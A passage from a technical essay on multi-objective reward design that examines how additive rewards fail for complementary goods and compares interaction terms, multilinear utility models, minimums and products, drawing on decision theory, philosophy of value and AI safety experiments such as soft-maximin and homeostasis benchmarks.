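| $x$ (plain sum) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| $\log x$ | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| $-1/x$ | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
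| $-1/x^2$ | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| minimum of the two | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The family is named after the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma=1/(1-r)$, which determines how prices affect these purchases. If right shoes cost $k$ times as much as left shoes, the agent buys $k^{\sigma}$ left shoes for each right shoe. Here $k$ is 2, so the agent buys 4 for square roots ($\sigma=2$), 2 for logarithms ($\sigma=1$) and about 1.4 for $-1/x$ ($\sigma=½$). For the minimum, $\sigma$ is 0 and prices don't affect the proportions.

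If the agent can buy only whole shoes, the approximation can be exact. With $-1/x$, the agent is indifferent between $(6,3)$ and $(4,4)$, and with any steeper curve in the family it buys exactly four pairs.

Changing the weights is a less reliable fix. Whatever the weights, an agent maximizing a weighted sum of the raw counts either buys only one kind of shoe or is indifferent to how it splits its budget. If it maximizes a weighted sum of logarithms instead, with weights of 1 for left shoes and 2 for right, it spends a third of its budget on left shoes and two thirds on right, which buys four of each. But if the prices swap, the same weights lead it to buy two left shoes and eight right, which makes two pairs when it could still afford four.

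### Lotteries after rescaling

The interaction term of the sum is 0 however steep the curves are, so the rescaled reward still fails the lottery test for anyone who cares whether goods arrive together. Suppose one lottery gives equal chances of $(1,1)$ and $(4,4)$, and another gives equal chances of $(1,4)$ and $(4,1)$. If the goods are left and right shoes, the first lottery yields 2.5 pairs on average and the second yields 1. If value is the product $xy$, the averages are 8.5 and 4. But the sum of logarithms has an expected value of 1.39 for both lotteries.

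Applying an increasing curve to the sum can restore the difference. For example, the exponential of $\log x+\log y$ is the product $xy$. But the result is no longer an additive reward, and its designer has to choose the outer curve based on the person's choices under risk.

Some methods also take averages before applying the curves. *AETDICE* (2026), which trains agents from recorded data using nonlinear combinations of objectives, separates the utility of a single run from the utility of the average over many runs. In one of its test configurations, an exponential curve rewards high scores on individual objectives within each run, and a sum of logarithms rewards balance between the averages. Together they favour specialised runs that balance out on average. Such a reward may suit objectives that can accumulate separately, but not complementary goods that have to arrive in the same run. An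 agent that collects 12 left shoes in half its runs and 12 right shoes in the other half averages 6 of each without ever making a pair.

### Zero points and units

A logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero. If a bundle has no right shoes, its score is minus infinity however many left shoes it contains. Any lottery with even a tiny chance of that bundle also has an expected score of minus infinity. The terms $-1/x$ and $-1/x^2$ have the same problem. A square root is defined at zero but not for negative scores, which are common when objectives include penalties.

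The usual fix is to add a constant inside the logarithm, which avoids the error but also changes the agent's choices. With $\log(x+1)+\log(y+1)$, the agent spends its shoe budget on 6.5 left shoes and 2.75 right shoes. Adding 10 instead of 1 gives 11 left and 0.5 right, and adding 12 gives 12 left and 0 right, the same as with the plain sum. A large constant makes the curve almost straight over the range the agent can reach.

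The zero point can also express a real requirement. *AETDICE* includes a term $\log(x-R)$, where $R$ is a safety threshold, so the penalty grows without limit as the score $x$ falls towards $R$. A simulated walking robot collapsed when it optimised only a ratio-type efficiency measure, and adding the safety term prevented this. A constant chosen only to avoid $\log 0$ also changes the trade-offs, but without representing any such requirement.

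Units matter as well, in different ways for different curves:

- With logarithms, counting shoes in dozens only subtracts a constant from the total, so choices stay the same.
- With square roots and other powers, changing one objective's unit changes its weight.
- With exponentials such as $-e^{-x}$, changing the unit changes how curved the term is. If the agent counts single shoes, it buys about 4.5 left and 3.8 right. If it counts dozens, it buys about 9.5 left and 1.2 right.

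Exponentials are less sensitive to where zero is set, because moving it only changes the term's weight. A designer therefore needs to know which features of each score are meaningful before choosing a curve. For example, a count of shoes has a natural zero, unlike a grade from 1 to 5.

### Balance and complementarity

In the shoe budget, more strongly curved terms move the agent towards the right answer. However, they represent balance, a tendency to divide effort among objectives instead of putting it all into one, rather than the need for pairs. Balance is a property of the agent's choices under a budget, while complementarity is a property of the values, and either can occur without the other.

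Rao (2026), in *Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation*, proves that balance can be optimal without complementarity. A learner divides a fixed amount of practice among several skills, practice has diminishing returns, and overall effectiveness is the sum of the skills. If the skills are identical, the unique best plan is to practise them all equally. Rao notes that summing the skills assumes each contributes independently.

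Two goods can be complements even when it is best to put everything into one of them. Suppose their combined value is $x^2+y^2+xy$. The cross-derivative is 1, so they are complements. But with 12 units to divide between them at equal prices, putting everything into one good gives 144 and an even split gives 108, because the increasing returns to each good outweigh the gain from combining them.

Rao's other cases show that a curve that levels off does not always produce balance. If a skill improves at a steady rate until mastery and then stops, the learner has no reason to prefer an even division below the mastery level. An S-shaped curve can favour neglecting some skills entirely. For example, squaring $1-e^{-x}$ gives a curve that starts flat, steepens and then levels off. By Rao's formula, the best amount of practice for each skill used is about 1.26 units, so with ten skills and a budget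 of about 5 units, the learner should practise four equally and ignore the other six. A designer who wants balance therefore has to check that each curve gets steadily flatter over its whole range.

Complementarity can be told from balance by fixing the amount of one good and checking whether the other loses value. If only one right shoe is available, someone who wants pairs needs one left shoe and has no use for another. An agent that maximises the sum of logarithms still spends all its remaining effort on left shoes, because their term doesn't depend on the number of right shoes.

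Researchers who simulate people's preferences often choose between the two without using these names. *ParetoChat* (2026) tests a language-model interface for choosing among designs with several objectives, partly on simulated users who lose value with the square of each objective's distance from its ideal score. An objective's marginal value is $2w_i(z_i^I-z_i)$, where $w_i$ is its weight, $z_i$ its score and $z_i^I$ its ideal score. Improving an objective therefore matters more the further it is from its ideal, regardless of how the other objectives score.

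*LILO* (2025), which searches for good designs using feedback in ordinary language, tests both kinds of preference. One simulated goal is a sum of terms that are steep below a target and shallow above it. In one test problem, each term's slope above the target is a tenth of its slope below. Another goal is a product, which the simulated user describes by saying that any low metric significantly reduces overall performance. Missing a target by a given amount lowers the sum equally whatever the other metrics are, but it lowers the product more when the others are good.

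### The soft-maximin experiments

One line of AI safety research used sums of curves to stop agents from pursuing one objective at the expense of the rest. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, wanted something between a plain sum and *maximin*, which maximises whichever objective is doing worst. Their most successful curve, SFELLA, is

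$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & x>0\\ 1-e^{-x} & x\le 0.\end{cases}$$

It turns a score of 10 into 2.4 but a score of −10 into about −22,000, so a badly failing objective dominates the total.

Smith and colleagues compared this with a thresholded method, which first raises an alignment score to a set level and only then improves performance. They used four small grid worlds, each with one performance objective and one alignment objective. In the two Bottles tasks, the agent delivered bottles and sometimes dropped one on the way. It could recover a dropped bottle in Unbreakable Bottles but not in Breakable Bottles. In Sokoban, it had to move a box without trapping it in a corner, and in Doors, it had to close the doors behind it. Agents trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated each condition 100 times. They also multiplied each objective's score by factors from 0.01 to 100.

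The table gives average scores during learning. The first number in each cell uses the original units, and the second is the best result over the five scales tried for the alignment score.

| Task | Thresholded method | SFELLA | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.81 / 1.81 | 6.54 / 6.54 | 1.48 / 6.05 |
| Doors | 3.87 / 3.87 | 4.38 / 8.29 | −0.47 / 5.75 |
| Sokoban | 10.76 / 10.76 | −10.29 / 10.92 | −14.97 / 10.86 |
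| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.09 / 28.79 | 27.99 / 28.74 | 28.76 / 28.77 |

In the original units, SFELLA beat the thresholded method on three of the four tasks but did far worse on Sokoban. After training, the best new curve and the thresholded method performed about equally, so the advantage came from making fewer mistakes while learning.

The second set of numbers weakens the case for the curve. Picking the best of five scales afterwards makes every method look better than it is, but it shows that a plain sum with a better weight performs nearly as well as SFELLA everywhere except Doors. This isn't surprising, because the final measure of success was a weighted combination that counted one unit of alignment as 10 to 50 units of performance and didn't require the objectives to be complements.

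SFELLA's results also depended on the units used. In Breakable Bottles, multiplying the alignment score by 100 lowered its result from 6.54 to −3.49. In Sokoban, multiplying it by 10 raised the result from −10.29 to 10.92. Smith and colleagues included a scaling factor for each objective in their general formula, but left them all at 1 and suggested that people or a value-learning method could set them later.

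In the main experiment, they applied the curve to the agent's estimates of future reward. When they instead applied it to each reward as it arrived, SFELLA lost its advantage in Breakable Bottles and did much worse than the thresholded method in Doors. In a third experiment, they replaced the smooth curve with steps by rounding scores before transforming them. Rounding the alignment score to the nearest 1 reduced SFELLA's result in Breakable Bottles to 4.08, and rounding it to the nearest 100 reduced the result to 1.39. This supports their explanation that the agent learned faster because a smooth curve responds to small changes in both objectives.

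### Homeostasis and its benchmarks

Pihlakas later developed the idea into a broader research agenda based on biology and economics. Bounded needs such as food and water get a target level, with penalties for both too little and too much. Open-ended goals such as wealth get diminishing returns. In the essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he proposes a reward for the bounded needs that subtracts a weighted squared distance from each target:

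$$-\sum_i w_i(x_i-t_i)^2.$$

An agent with this reward gains little from perfecting a need it has almost met, and it can rest once every need is at its target. Pihlakas argues that this removes much of the incentive for extreme behaviour and makes the agent easier to interrupt. He also notes that the agent may devote all its effort to a need it can never meet, because the squared penalty rewards progress most on whichever need is furthest from its target.

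The essay calls these objectives "conjunctive", meaning that the agent has to meet all of them to a sufficient level. The formula imposes a weaker condition. Suppose an animal needs both food and water to survive, and the formula subtracts 100 points for each one it lacks. An equal chance of having both or neither averages −100 points, and so does having exactly one for certain, although the animal has a one-half chance of surviving in the first case and is sure to die in the second. The squared penalties stop an agent from neglecting water to collect more food than it needs, but they don't represent how food is useless to an animal with no water.

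*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025), a benchmark paper, says that plain summation would be adequate only for *perfect substitutes*, goods that a person will always trade at a fixed rate. This is true of a weighted sum of raw amounts but not of every additive reward, since a sum of logarithms favours balanced bundles. The paper gives left and right shoes as an example of perfect complements and says that its benchmarks do not yet implement such goods.

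The eight main benchmarks are grid worlds in which agents collect food, drink, gold and silver, avoid danger, or share resources. Pihlakas trained standard reinforcement-learning algorithms for about a million steps in each of 100 trials, then tested them for 100 episodes of 400 steps. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes. Of these algorithms, DQN did best on the simplest task, and its column shows the range over three network designs.

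| Benchmark | Random actions | DQN | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.86 to 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Food with a target level | −90.75 | −91.56 to −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink with target levels | −181.76 | −184.37 to −182.10 | 16.12 |
| Food, drink, gold and silver | −176.47 | −182.89 to −173.47 | 16.82 |

DQN collected unlimited food almost perfectly but did about as badly as random actions once food had a target level. The handwritten rules scored well under the same conditions, so the task was feasible. DQN failed with only one need, so the failure can't be one of handling complementary goods. Adding drink roughly doubled both the random agent's loss and the handwritten agent's gain, as expected if the benchmark scores the two needs separately and adds the scores.

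The gold and silver task could test complements with a small change to its scoring. The agent already has to collect both metals, with optional diminishing returns on each. If the score counted only the smaller of the two coin totals, gold would add nothing to the score of an agent that had no silver.

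## Adding terms for combinations of goods

No curve on the printer's score or the ink's score can supply the 8 points that the pair is worth beyond its parts. A designer can keep the addition and supply those points with an extra term that counts only when both goods are present. If $p$ and $i$ are 1 for a good that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the reward is

$$p+i+8pi.$$

This gives every bundle the value listed in the table, so the expected values of lotteries A and B are also correct. The reward is still a sum, but it is no longer additive in the two original objectives, because its last term depends on both.

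### Splitting a table of values into terms

The same method works for any number of goods that are each present or absent. Give the empty bundle a value of 0. The term for a single good is its value alone. The term for a pair is whatever remains of the pair's value after subtracting the two single terms, the term for a triple is whatever remains after subtracting its three single terms and three pair terms, and so on. If $v(S)$ is the value of bundle $S$ and $m(S)$ is its term, the general formulas, which Grabisch and Labreuche use under the name Möbius transform, are

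$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m(T),\qquad m(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

The second formula is an inclusion-exclusion sum, which alternately adds and subtracts the values of smaller bundles. For a printer, ink and paper, the triple term is the value of all three, minus the values of the three pairs, plus the values of the three single goods. When only the complete set has value, as in the lottery test's example, the triple term is 10 and every other term is 0.

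The sign of a triple term doesn't show whether the goods are complements. For example, three copies of a door key are worth 1 in total, the same as one copy, because any copy opens the door. Each single term is 1 and each pair term is −1, so these six terms cancel, and the triple term has to be +1 to make the total 1, even though the keys are never complements. The interaction between two goods when a third is present is their pair term plus the triple term. This is −1 + 1 = 0 for two keys when the person already has the third, and 0 + 10 = 10 for the printer and ink when there is paper.

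When goods come in varying amounts, each term is a function of those amounts instead of a single number. In the example of shoes with a resale value, the terms are $0.1x$, $0.1y$ and the pair term $\min(x,y)$.

The difficulty is the number of terms. For ten yes-or-no goods, the counts are:

| Largest group with its own term | Terms of that size | Total terms |
|---|---|---|
| One good | 10 | 10 |
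| Two goods | 45 | 55 |
| Three goods | 120 | 175 |
| All ten goods | 1 | 1,023 |

The full set of terms needs as many numbers as the table of values it replaces. If each good has five levels instead of two, the terms for single goods and pairs need 760 numbers in total, and the full set needs 9,765,624. The method saves work only if the designer can leave out most of the terms.

### Choosing which groups to keep

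A *generalised additive model* is a utility that is a sum of terms over groups of goods, where the groups may overlap:

$$u(x)=u_1(x_{I_1})+\dots+u_m(x_{I_m}).$$

Here $x_{I_j}$ means the levels of the goods in group $j$. Fishburn introduced the model in 1967 and proved exactly when it holds. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) state the condition that the person must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities to every combination of levels within each group. If every group contains one good, this is additive independence. If one group contains all the goods, the condition always holds.

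Suppose someone wants headphones and a car mount for their phone. Each accessory is useful only with the phone, and neither affects the usefulness of the other, so the groups are {phone, headphones} and {phone, mount}. The person is certain to have the phone and compares two lotteries. The first gives both accessories or neither, with equal probability. The second gives only the headphones or only the mount, with equal probability. Both lotteries give the phone with headphones half the time and the phone with a mount half the time, so the model fits only if the person is indifferent between them.

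The condition can also be used to test whether pair terms are enough for three goods. One lottery gives equal chances of the printer alone, the ink alone, the paper alone, or all three. Another gives equal chances of nothing or any one of the three pairs. For any two of the goods, both lotteries give a one-quarter chance each of getting both, only the first, only the second, or neither. A reward made of single and pair terms therefore has the same expected value under both lotteries. But a person who gets 10 from all three goods and nothing from any smaller set values the first lottery at 2.5 and the second at 0. In general, the first lottery's value minus the second's is a quarter of the triple term.

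*Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) uses a diagram to find the groups. Each good is a point, and a line joins two goods unless they are additively independent once the levels of all the others are fixed. In the phone example, a line joins the phone to each accessory, but no line joins one accessory to another. Goods that are all joined to one another form a group. The diagram can make a group larger than necessary, because three goods with only pair terms produce the same triangle as three goods with a triple term.

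Bacchus and Grove also prove that if one correct model omits the term for one combination of goods, and another correct model omits the term for a second combination, then some correct model omits both. The person's preferences therefore determine which combinations must have terms in the reward.

Grouping goods also reduces the work of calculating expected rewards, because an agent needs the probabilities of combinations within each group, but not the probability of every complete bundle.

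### Why a term has no meaning by itself

Preferences determine which groups are necessary, but not the numbers in each term when groups share a good. Suppose the phone can be old or new, and the headphones term gives 10 points to headphones with the old phone and 5 to headphones with the new one. A designer can subtract 5 from every entry in that term with the old phone, add 5 to every entry with the new phone, and make the opposite changes in the mount term. Every bundle keeps its total, but the two entries are now 5 and 10. The headphones term alone therefore doesn't show which phone the person prefers, even when they have headphones. This is Braziunas and Boutilier's numerical example with goods added, and they describe the value as flowing between terms through the good they share.

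Grabisch and Labreuche give an example in which the standard way of constructing the terms produces a misleading one. The utility is

$$U(x,y,z)=y+xz+\max(x,y),$$

which never falls when the amount of any good rises. With zero of everything as the reference bundle, the construction gives $2y$, $x(z+1)$ and $-\min(x,y)$. The last term falls as both goods increase, although having more of both is an improvement. They conclude that the terms have no well-defined meaning, and note that the result also depends on the order in which the designer lists the groups.

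Braziunas and Boutilier address the same difficulty by fixing a reference bundle and measuring each group while the goods it interacts with stay at their reference levels. These measurements have a clear meaning because they describe choices between actual bundles. The terms built from them combine several measurements, so reading a single term as a preference is still a mistake.

Some comparisons stay the same under any such shift. With the old phone fixed, the gain from adding headphones is the same in both versions of the phone example, because the shift changed both entries by the same amount. In Grabisch and Labreuche's example, the interaction between $x$ and $y$ when both rise from 0 to 1 is −1 whether the term is $\max(x,y)$ or $-\min(x,y)$.

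Two versions of a reward that give every bundle the same score can become different rewards if the designer later halves the weight of the headphones term in each. The safe way to edit a weight is to calculate the scores of whole bundles before and after the change.

Grabisch and Labreuche prove a result for models with only single and pair terms. If each good has finitely many levels, and a better level of any good never lowers the total, the designer can always choose terms that are never negative and never fall when a good improves. This makes the model easier to inspect and reduces the number of conditions needed to keep the total from falling. That number grows exponentially with the number of goods if the designer checks the total directly, but only with the square of the number of goods if the designer checks the terms.

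### The multilinear form

A pair term in a generalised additive model can be any function of the two goods. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives describes a more restricted form, in which each combination term is one coefficient times a product of single-good curves.

The condition for it is *utility independence*. One good is utility independent of the others if the person's choices between lotteries over that good don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. This allows the goods to interact, unlike additive independence. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, derives the form for two goods:

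1. If the person's choices between lotteries over $x$ never depend on $y$, changing $y$ can only change the zero and unit of their utility for $x$, so $u(x,y)=g(y)+f(y)\,u(x,y_0)$, where $y_0$ is a reference level and $f$ is positive.
2. The same holds with the goods exchanged. With $u(x_0,y_0)=0$, equating the two expressions shows that $f(y)-1$ divided by $u(x_0,y)$ equals a quantity that depends only on $x$.
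3. Something that depends only on $y$ can equal something that depends only on $x$ if both are constant. Calling the constant $k$ gives

$$u(x,y)=u(x,y_0)+u(x_0,y)+k\,u(x,y_0)\,u(x_0,y).$$

For the printer and ink, $k=(10-1-1)/(1\times1)=8$. The multiplier $f$ is then $1+8\times1=9$, so the printer is worth nine times as much with ink as without it.

If $k$ is positive, the goods are complements at every level. The interaction term for raising both goods is $k$ times the gain on one curve times the gain on the other, so it is positive whenever both gains are. The size of $k$ depends on the unit of utility. Rescaling the printer table so that the pair is worth 1 and each item 0.1 changes $k$ to 80 but leaves the multiplier at 9.

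Bacchus and Grove illustrate the condition with health and wealth. Being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, health alone 2, wealth alone 1, and neither 0. The person prefers the lottery with the higher chance of health whether or not they are wealthy, and the one with the higher chance of wealth whether or not they are healthy. Each good is therefore utility independent of the other, and $k$ is $(5-2-1)/(2\times1)=1$. A lottery that gives each of the four outcomes an equal chance is worth 2, while one that gives an equal chance of both goods or neither is worth 2.5, even though the chance of health is one half in both lotteries, as is the chance of wealth.

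With yes-or-no goods, utility independence requires only that the better level of each good never changes. With amounts, it also requires that preferences between gambles over one good don't depend on how much of the other someone has. Perfect complements violate this. Someone whose utility is the number of pairs of shoes they own, and who has five right shoes, prefers an equal chance of zero or five left shoes to two left shoes for certain, because the gamble gives 2.5 pairs on average instead of 2. With one right shoe, they have the opposite preference, because the gamble gives 0.5 pairs on average instead of 1. No multilinear utility fits both preferences, but a generalised additive model can use $\min(x,y)$ as its pair term, where $x$ and $y$ are the numbers of left and right shoes.

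For more than two goods, Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, write the general form as

$$u(x)=\sum_{S}\pi_S\prod_{j\in S}u_j(x_j),$$

where the sum runs over all subsets of the goods. Each good needs one curve, but the number of coefficients $\pi_S$ can still reach 1,023 for ten goods. Bacchus and Grove, following Keeney and Raiffa, report that it is enough for each good to be utility independent of all the rest. If every group of goods is also utility independent of the rest, the utility is either a plain sum or satisfies

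$$1+Ku(x)=\prod_j\bigl(1+Kk_ju_j(x_j)\bigr),$$

with one constant $K$ for all the interactions. For the printer and ink, this says that $1+8\times10=9\times9$.

The conditions for this form are also easier to check than they sound. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1974) shows that a designer needs only as many assumptions as there are attributes, and that each assumption concerns either trade-offs between two attributes or lotteries over one.

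However, expanding the product gives each pair of goods the coefficient $Kk_ik_j$, with the same constant $K$ for every pair. If more of every good is an improvement, the pairs are therefore either all complements or all substitutes. The travel agent's customer treats a flight and a hotel as complements but two outings as substitutes, so representing these preferences requires the general multilinear form or separate terms for the two pairs.

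When $K$ is positive, taking the logarithm of $1+Ku$ turns the product into a sum that ranks all sure bundles correctly. Such preferences pass the reversal and cancellation tests and fail only the lottery test. The multiplicative form is therefore useful when a designer's sum already ranks sure bundles correctly but misjudges risky choices. It can't represent preferences in which a wine goes with fish but not with meat.

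### Whether better objectives would remove the interaction

All these models treat the original objectives as correct and add a term for the interaction. Schwarz would question the objectives. On his view, a thing is good because it has good features, and some of those features are *ultimate*, meaning nothing further explains why they are good. A combination of two ultimate goods isn't automatically a third. Someone who wants to be rich and wants to be famous would be glad to be both, but the two original desires already explain why. So when adding up the values of the listed goods gives the wrong total, he concludes that the list of ultimate goods is wrong.

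The printer is a favourable case for him because hardly anyone wants a printer or a cartridge for its own sake. The owner wants both in order to print. Treating the two objects as ultimate objectives confused the means with the end, and the 8 points show where the mistake was.

His treatment of Kant works better still, because it doesn't have to lengthen the list. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives illustrative values to the view that happiness is good for the virtuous and bad for the vicious:

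| Person | Value | Virtuous | Gets what they deserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | yes | yes |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | yes | no |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | no | yes |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | no | no |

This is a reversal, so no sum of separate scores for virtue and happiness fits the values. If "getting what one deserves" replaces happiness as the second objective, each value is exactly 4 points for virtue plus 2 for desert. There are still two objectives, and a person can have either without the other. Brown credits this redescription to Graham Oddie.

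G. E. Moore took the opposite view in 1903, holding that some wholes are *organic unities*, whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Brown gives the example of a painting that is good because its two halves contrast. Neither half contains any contrast, so the value of the whole isn't present in either. Schwarz could answer that the contrast is itself a good feature that the list omitted. Moore's defender would then say that this feature belongs to the whole painting and to neither half, which is what makes the painting an organic unity.

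#### When additivity excludes something

Brown argues that the dispute has substance only when the parts can exist on their own. Someone can cut the painting in two and hang one half, so people can judge that half's value separately. But a statement such as "this person is happy" is never true by itself, because the person is also either virtuous or vicious, and the value of the situation depends on which. Brown calls such parts *incomplete*, and argues that their separate values make no practical difference because people choose between complete situations.

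For incomplete parts, Brown proves that additivity places no limits at all on the values of complete outcomes. His construction takes "not this exact outcome" as a part, for each possible outcome. Applied to the printer table, it gives these values:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| not having neither good | 4 |
| not having the printer alone | 3 |
| not having the ink alone | 3 |
| not having both goods | −6 |

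A person with both goods has the first three parts, worth 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. A person with only the printer has the first, third and fourth, worth 4 + 3 − 6 = 1. The totals for the other two rows also match, and the same method works for any other table. Brown accepts that these parts don't explain why the owner wants to print, but says his subject is only whether the totals can match.

If any combination of goods can count as an objective, the claim that value is additive excludes nothing. Schwarz accepts this, since he offers additivity only as a rule for describing values. But his examples show how much the revised descriptions can differ. In one, he adds being able to focus to cycling and music, and this added value would also explain a dislike of other distractions. In another, he allows that someone who wants to be rich and wants to be famous might have "not being both" as a further ultimate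 value, which amounts to a negative interaction term.

Oddie's stricter version of additivity requires at least two factors that can vary independently, so that every combination of their levels is possible. For four outcomes and two yes-or-no factors, the best and worst outcomes must then have the same total value as the two in the middle. Brown's values for Kant meet this condition, since 6 + 0 = 4 + 2, but the printer table doesn't, because 10 + 0 is more than 1 + 1. "Being able to print" can't serve as a third factor under Oddie's requirement, since the table has no outcome in which the owner has both goods but can't print. A pair of shoes that is worth something only when complete also fails, even if the sum only has to match the ranking.

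Brown considers this restriction arbitrary. If there are exactly five complete outcomes, for example, no set of independent factors can produce them, because five is prime. That is a reasonable complaint about a general theory of value. But a reward designer has a practical reason to want independent objectives, since an additive reward is convenient because the designer can vary and assess each objective separately.

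#### The solvability objection

Schwarz's case for addition relies on theorems that derive a sum from separability. A commenter on his essay questioned one of the theorems' technical assumptions, restricted solvability. Under this assumption, if two outcomes differ in only one component and a third outcome has a value between theirs, then setting that component to some level must give an outcome equal in value to the third.

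Redescribed objectives can easily violate this. For example, one component might combine a person's happiness with whether they deserve it, so that the happiness of the deserving always matters more. It might be worth between 0 and 2 for an undeserving person and between 10 and 12 for a deserving one. No level of happiness gives a value of 6, so if matching another outcome requires a 6, no match exists. "Being able to print" has a similar gap, because it is worth either 0 or 8.

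The commenter suggested filling the gaps with imaginary outcomes, finding a sum for the larger set, and then discarding the imaginary outcomes. Schwarz agreed that this might work but left the question open. It can work only if the original ranking already fits some sum, because adding imaginary outcomes can't remove a contradiction among the real ones. A sum may still exist when there are gaps, but separability alone no longer guarantees one, so the designer has to run the cancellation test on the new list.

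### What a new objective gives a designer

Replacing the pair term with an objective for "being able to print" changes none of the scores in the printer table, but it can improve the reward in situations outside the table. Suppose the owner can already use a printer at the library. The reward $p+i+8pi$ still gives 8 points for having both a printer and ink when the owner buys them for home. A reward that scores the ability to print already includes those 8 points, so the purchase adds only the 2 points for the objects. The designer can check whether this prediction matches the owner's preferences. An objective for "having both a printer and ink" would lead to the same predictions as the pair term, so adopting it wouldn't help the designer.

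The new objective also needs its own measurement. Separate records of whether there is a printer and whether there is ink are enough to calculate $pi$, but they don't show whether someone can use a library printer or has a cartridge that doesn't fit. An agent that plans under uncertainty needs the probability of being able to print, which can't be calculated from the separate probabilities of the two goods alone.

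The designer also can no longer ask about each objective while holding the others fixed. Asking what the ability to print is worth to someone with neither a printer nor ink at home makes no sense unless they can print some other way. The designer has to ask about complete bundles instead, and still needs all four rows of the table to find the 8 points.

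## Replacing the sum with minimums, products or priorities

Instead of adding terms to a sum, a designer can combine the objectives' scores by a different rule. *Scalarisation* is the general name for turning a list of objective scores into one number, and the weighted sum is only the most common way to do it. The choice of rule matters even for simple bundles. Here are three bundles of shoes, with the number of left shoes first:

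- A is (3, 3), which makes three pairs.
- B is (2, 100), which makes two pairs and leaves 98 right shoes over.
- C is (0, 200), which makes no pairs.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 6 | 102 | 200 | C, B, A |
| Product | 9 | 200 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Minimum | 3 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Threshold of 3 for each kind | passes | fails | fails | A, then B and C level |
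| Most right shoes, with a floor of 2 left shoes | 3 | 100 | below the floor | B, A |
| Priority to left shoes | 3 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Priority to right shoes | 3 | 100 | 200 | C, B, A |

Someone who wants pairs ranks A first, then B, then C. The minimum gives this order, but so do priority to left shoes and the weighted sum $98x+y$, which scores the bundles 297, 296 and 200. None of the three bundles has more left shoes than right, so they don't test how each rule treats a shortage of right shoes. A fourth bundle, with 100 left shoes and 2 right shoes, distinguishes the minimum from the other two rules. The minimum scores it 2, below A, while the other two rank it above A.

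### The minimum

The minimum scores a bundle by its scarcest good, so it ranks perfect complements correctly, including the ties that no sum can reproduce. It also works under risk if every pair of shoes is worth the same. For goods used in other proportions, the designer rescales the amounts before taking the minimum. A bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so the number of bicycles is the smaller of the number of frames and half the number of wheels.

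Timonin (2016), in *Choquet integral in decision analysis*, reports a test by Bouyssou and colleagues for whether any rule of this kind fits a ranking. If changing one good makes a bundle worse, the bundle must stay worse than it was, whatever happens to the other goods. Shoes pass, because no number of right shoes makes up for losing a left shoe from three pairs. The printer and ink fail, because someone who has only the printer is worse off without it, but getting the ink instead makes up for the loss completely.

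Taking the minimum compares an amount of one good with an amount of another, so both need a common scale. If the designer counts right shoes in dozens, A becomes (3, 0.25) and B becomes (2, 8.3), so B now has the higher minimum.

The mistake is obvious with shoes but harder to spot when the scores are grades. Timonin discusses a study that combined hotel reviewers' star ratings for price, location and other features. The study treated the same number of stars as the same satisfaction on every feature, an assumption for which Timonin sees no real evidence. A reward that takes the minimum of a correctness grade and a brevity grade relies on the same assumption.

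*On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick, 2008) proposes two reference levels for each objective. The person names a neutral level, which is neither attractive nor unattractive, and a good level, which would satisfy them completely. The designer scores these levels 0 and 1 for every objective. Scores are then comparable across objectives, provided the person means the same thing by "good" for each one.

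Even when the objectives share a common scale, the minimum gives an agent little guidance. An agent with no shoes earns nothing for getting just one, left or right, although it needs both. The reward also depends entirely on the lowest score, so any error in that score becomes an error in the reward.

### The product

The product $xy$ assumes that doubling one good always makes up for halving the other. This is true of the length and width of a rectangular garden valued by its area. The wider the garden, the more area another metre of length adds. But the product ranks shoes wrongly. It gives 9 to A, which has three shoes for each foot, and 200 to B, which has two for one foot and 100 for the other, although B makes one pair fewer.

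Like the sum of logarithms, the product is sensitive to the zero point. If the designer adds 1 to each count to avoid zeros, A scores 16, B scores 303 and C scores 201, so C overtakes A.

#### Pleasure, kittens and mathematics

One forum exchange about human values shows why people find the product attractive. A commenter considers someone who values pleasure, kittens and mathematical knowledge, with the utility

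$$100\times\text{pleasure}+50\times\text{kittens}+25\times\text{maths}.$$

A unit of pleasure costs \$10, a kitten costs \$1 and a unit of mathematics costs \$20. Kittens give 50 points per dollar, pleasure 10 and mathematics 1.25. These rates never change, so the person should spend all their money on kittens, however many they already have.

The commenter suggests multiplying instead:

$$\text{pleasure}^3\times\text{kittens}^2\times\text{maths}.$$

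The exponents act as weights. Someone with 100 kittens and 2 units of mathematics gains about 2% from another kitten and 50% from another unit of mathematics. Mathematics costs 20 times as much, so its gain per dollar is 2.5%, still more than the kitten's. After that purchase, the next unit of mathematics would add 33%, or 1.7% per dollar, so kittens are the better buy again. For someone starting with nothing but \$120, buying 6 units of pleasure, 40 kittens and 1 unit of mathematics maximizes the product, whereas buying 120 kittens maximizes the weighted sum.

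Another participant objected that this repeats the original mistake, since there is no more reason for utility to be a product than a sum, or to be mathematically elegant at all when nothing else about humans is. The commenter replied that the product was only one way to avoid the fixation, but that it is the only possible formula if utility is linear in each value when the others stay fixed, perhaps after rescaling the values. The commenter thought this might be a useful approximation but not true of human utility in general, and the objector agreed.

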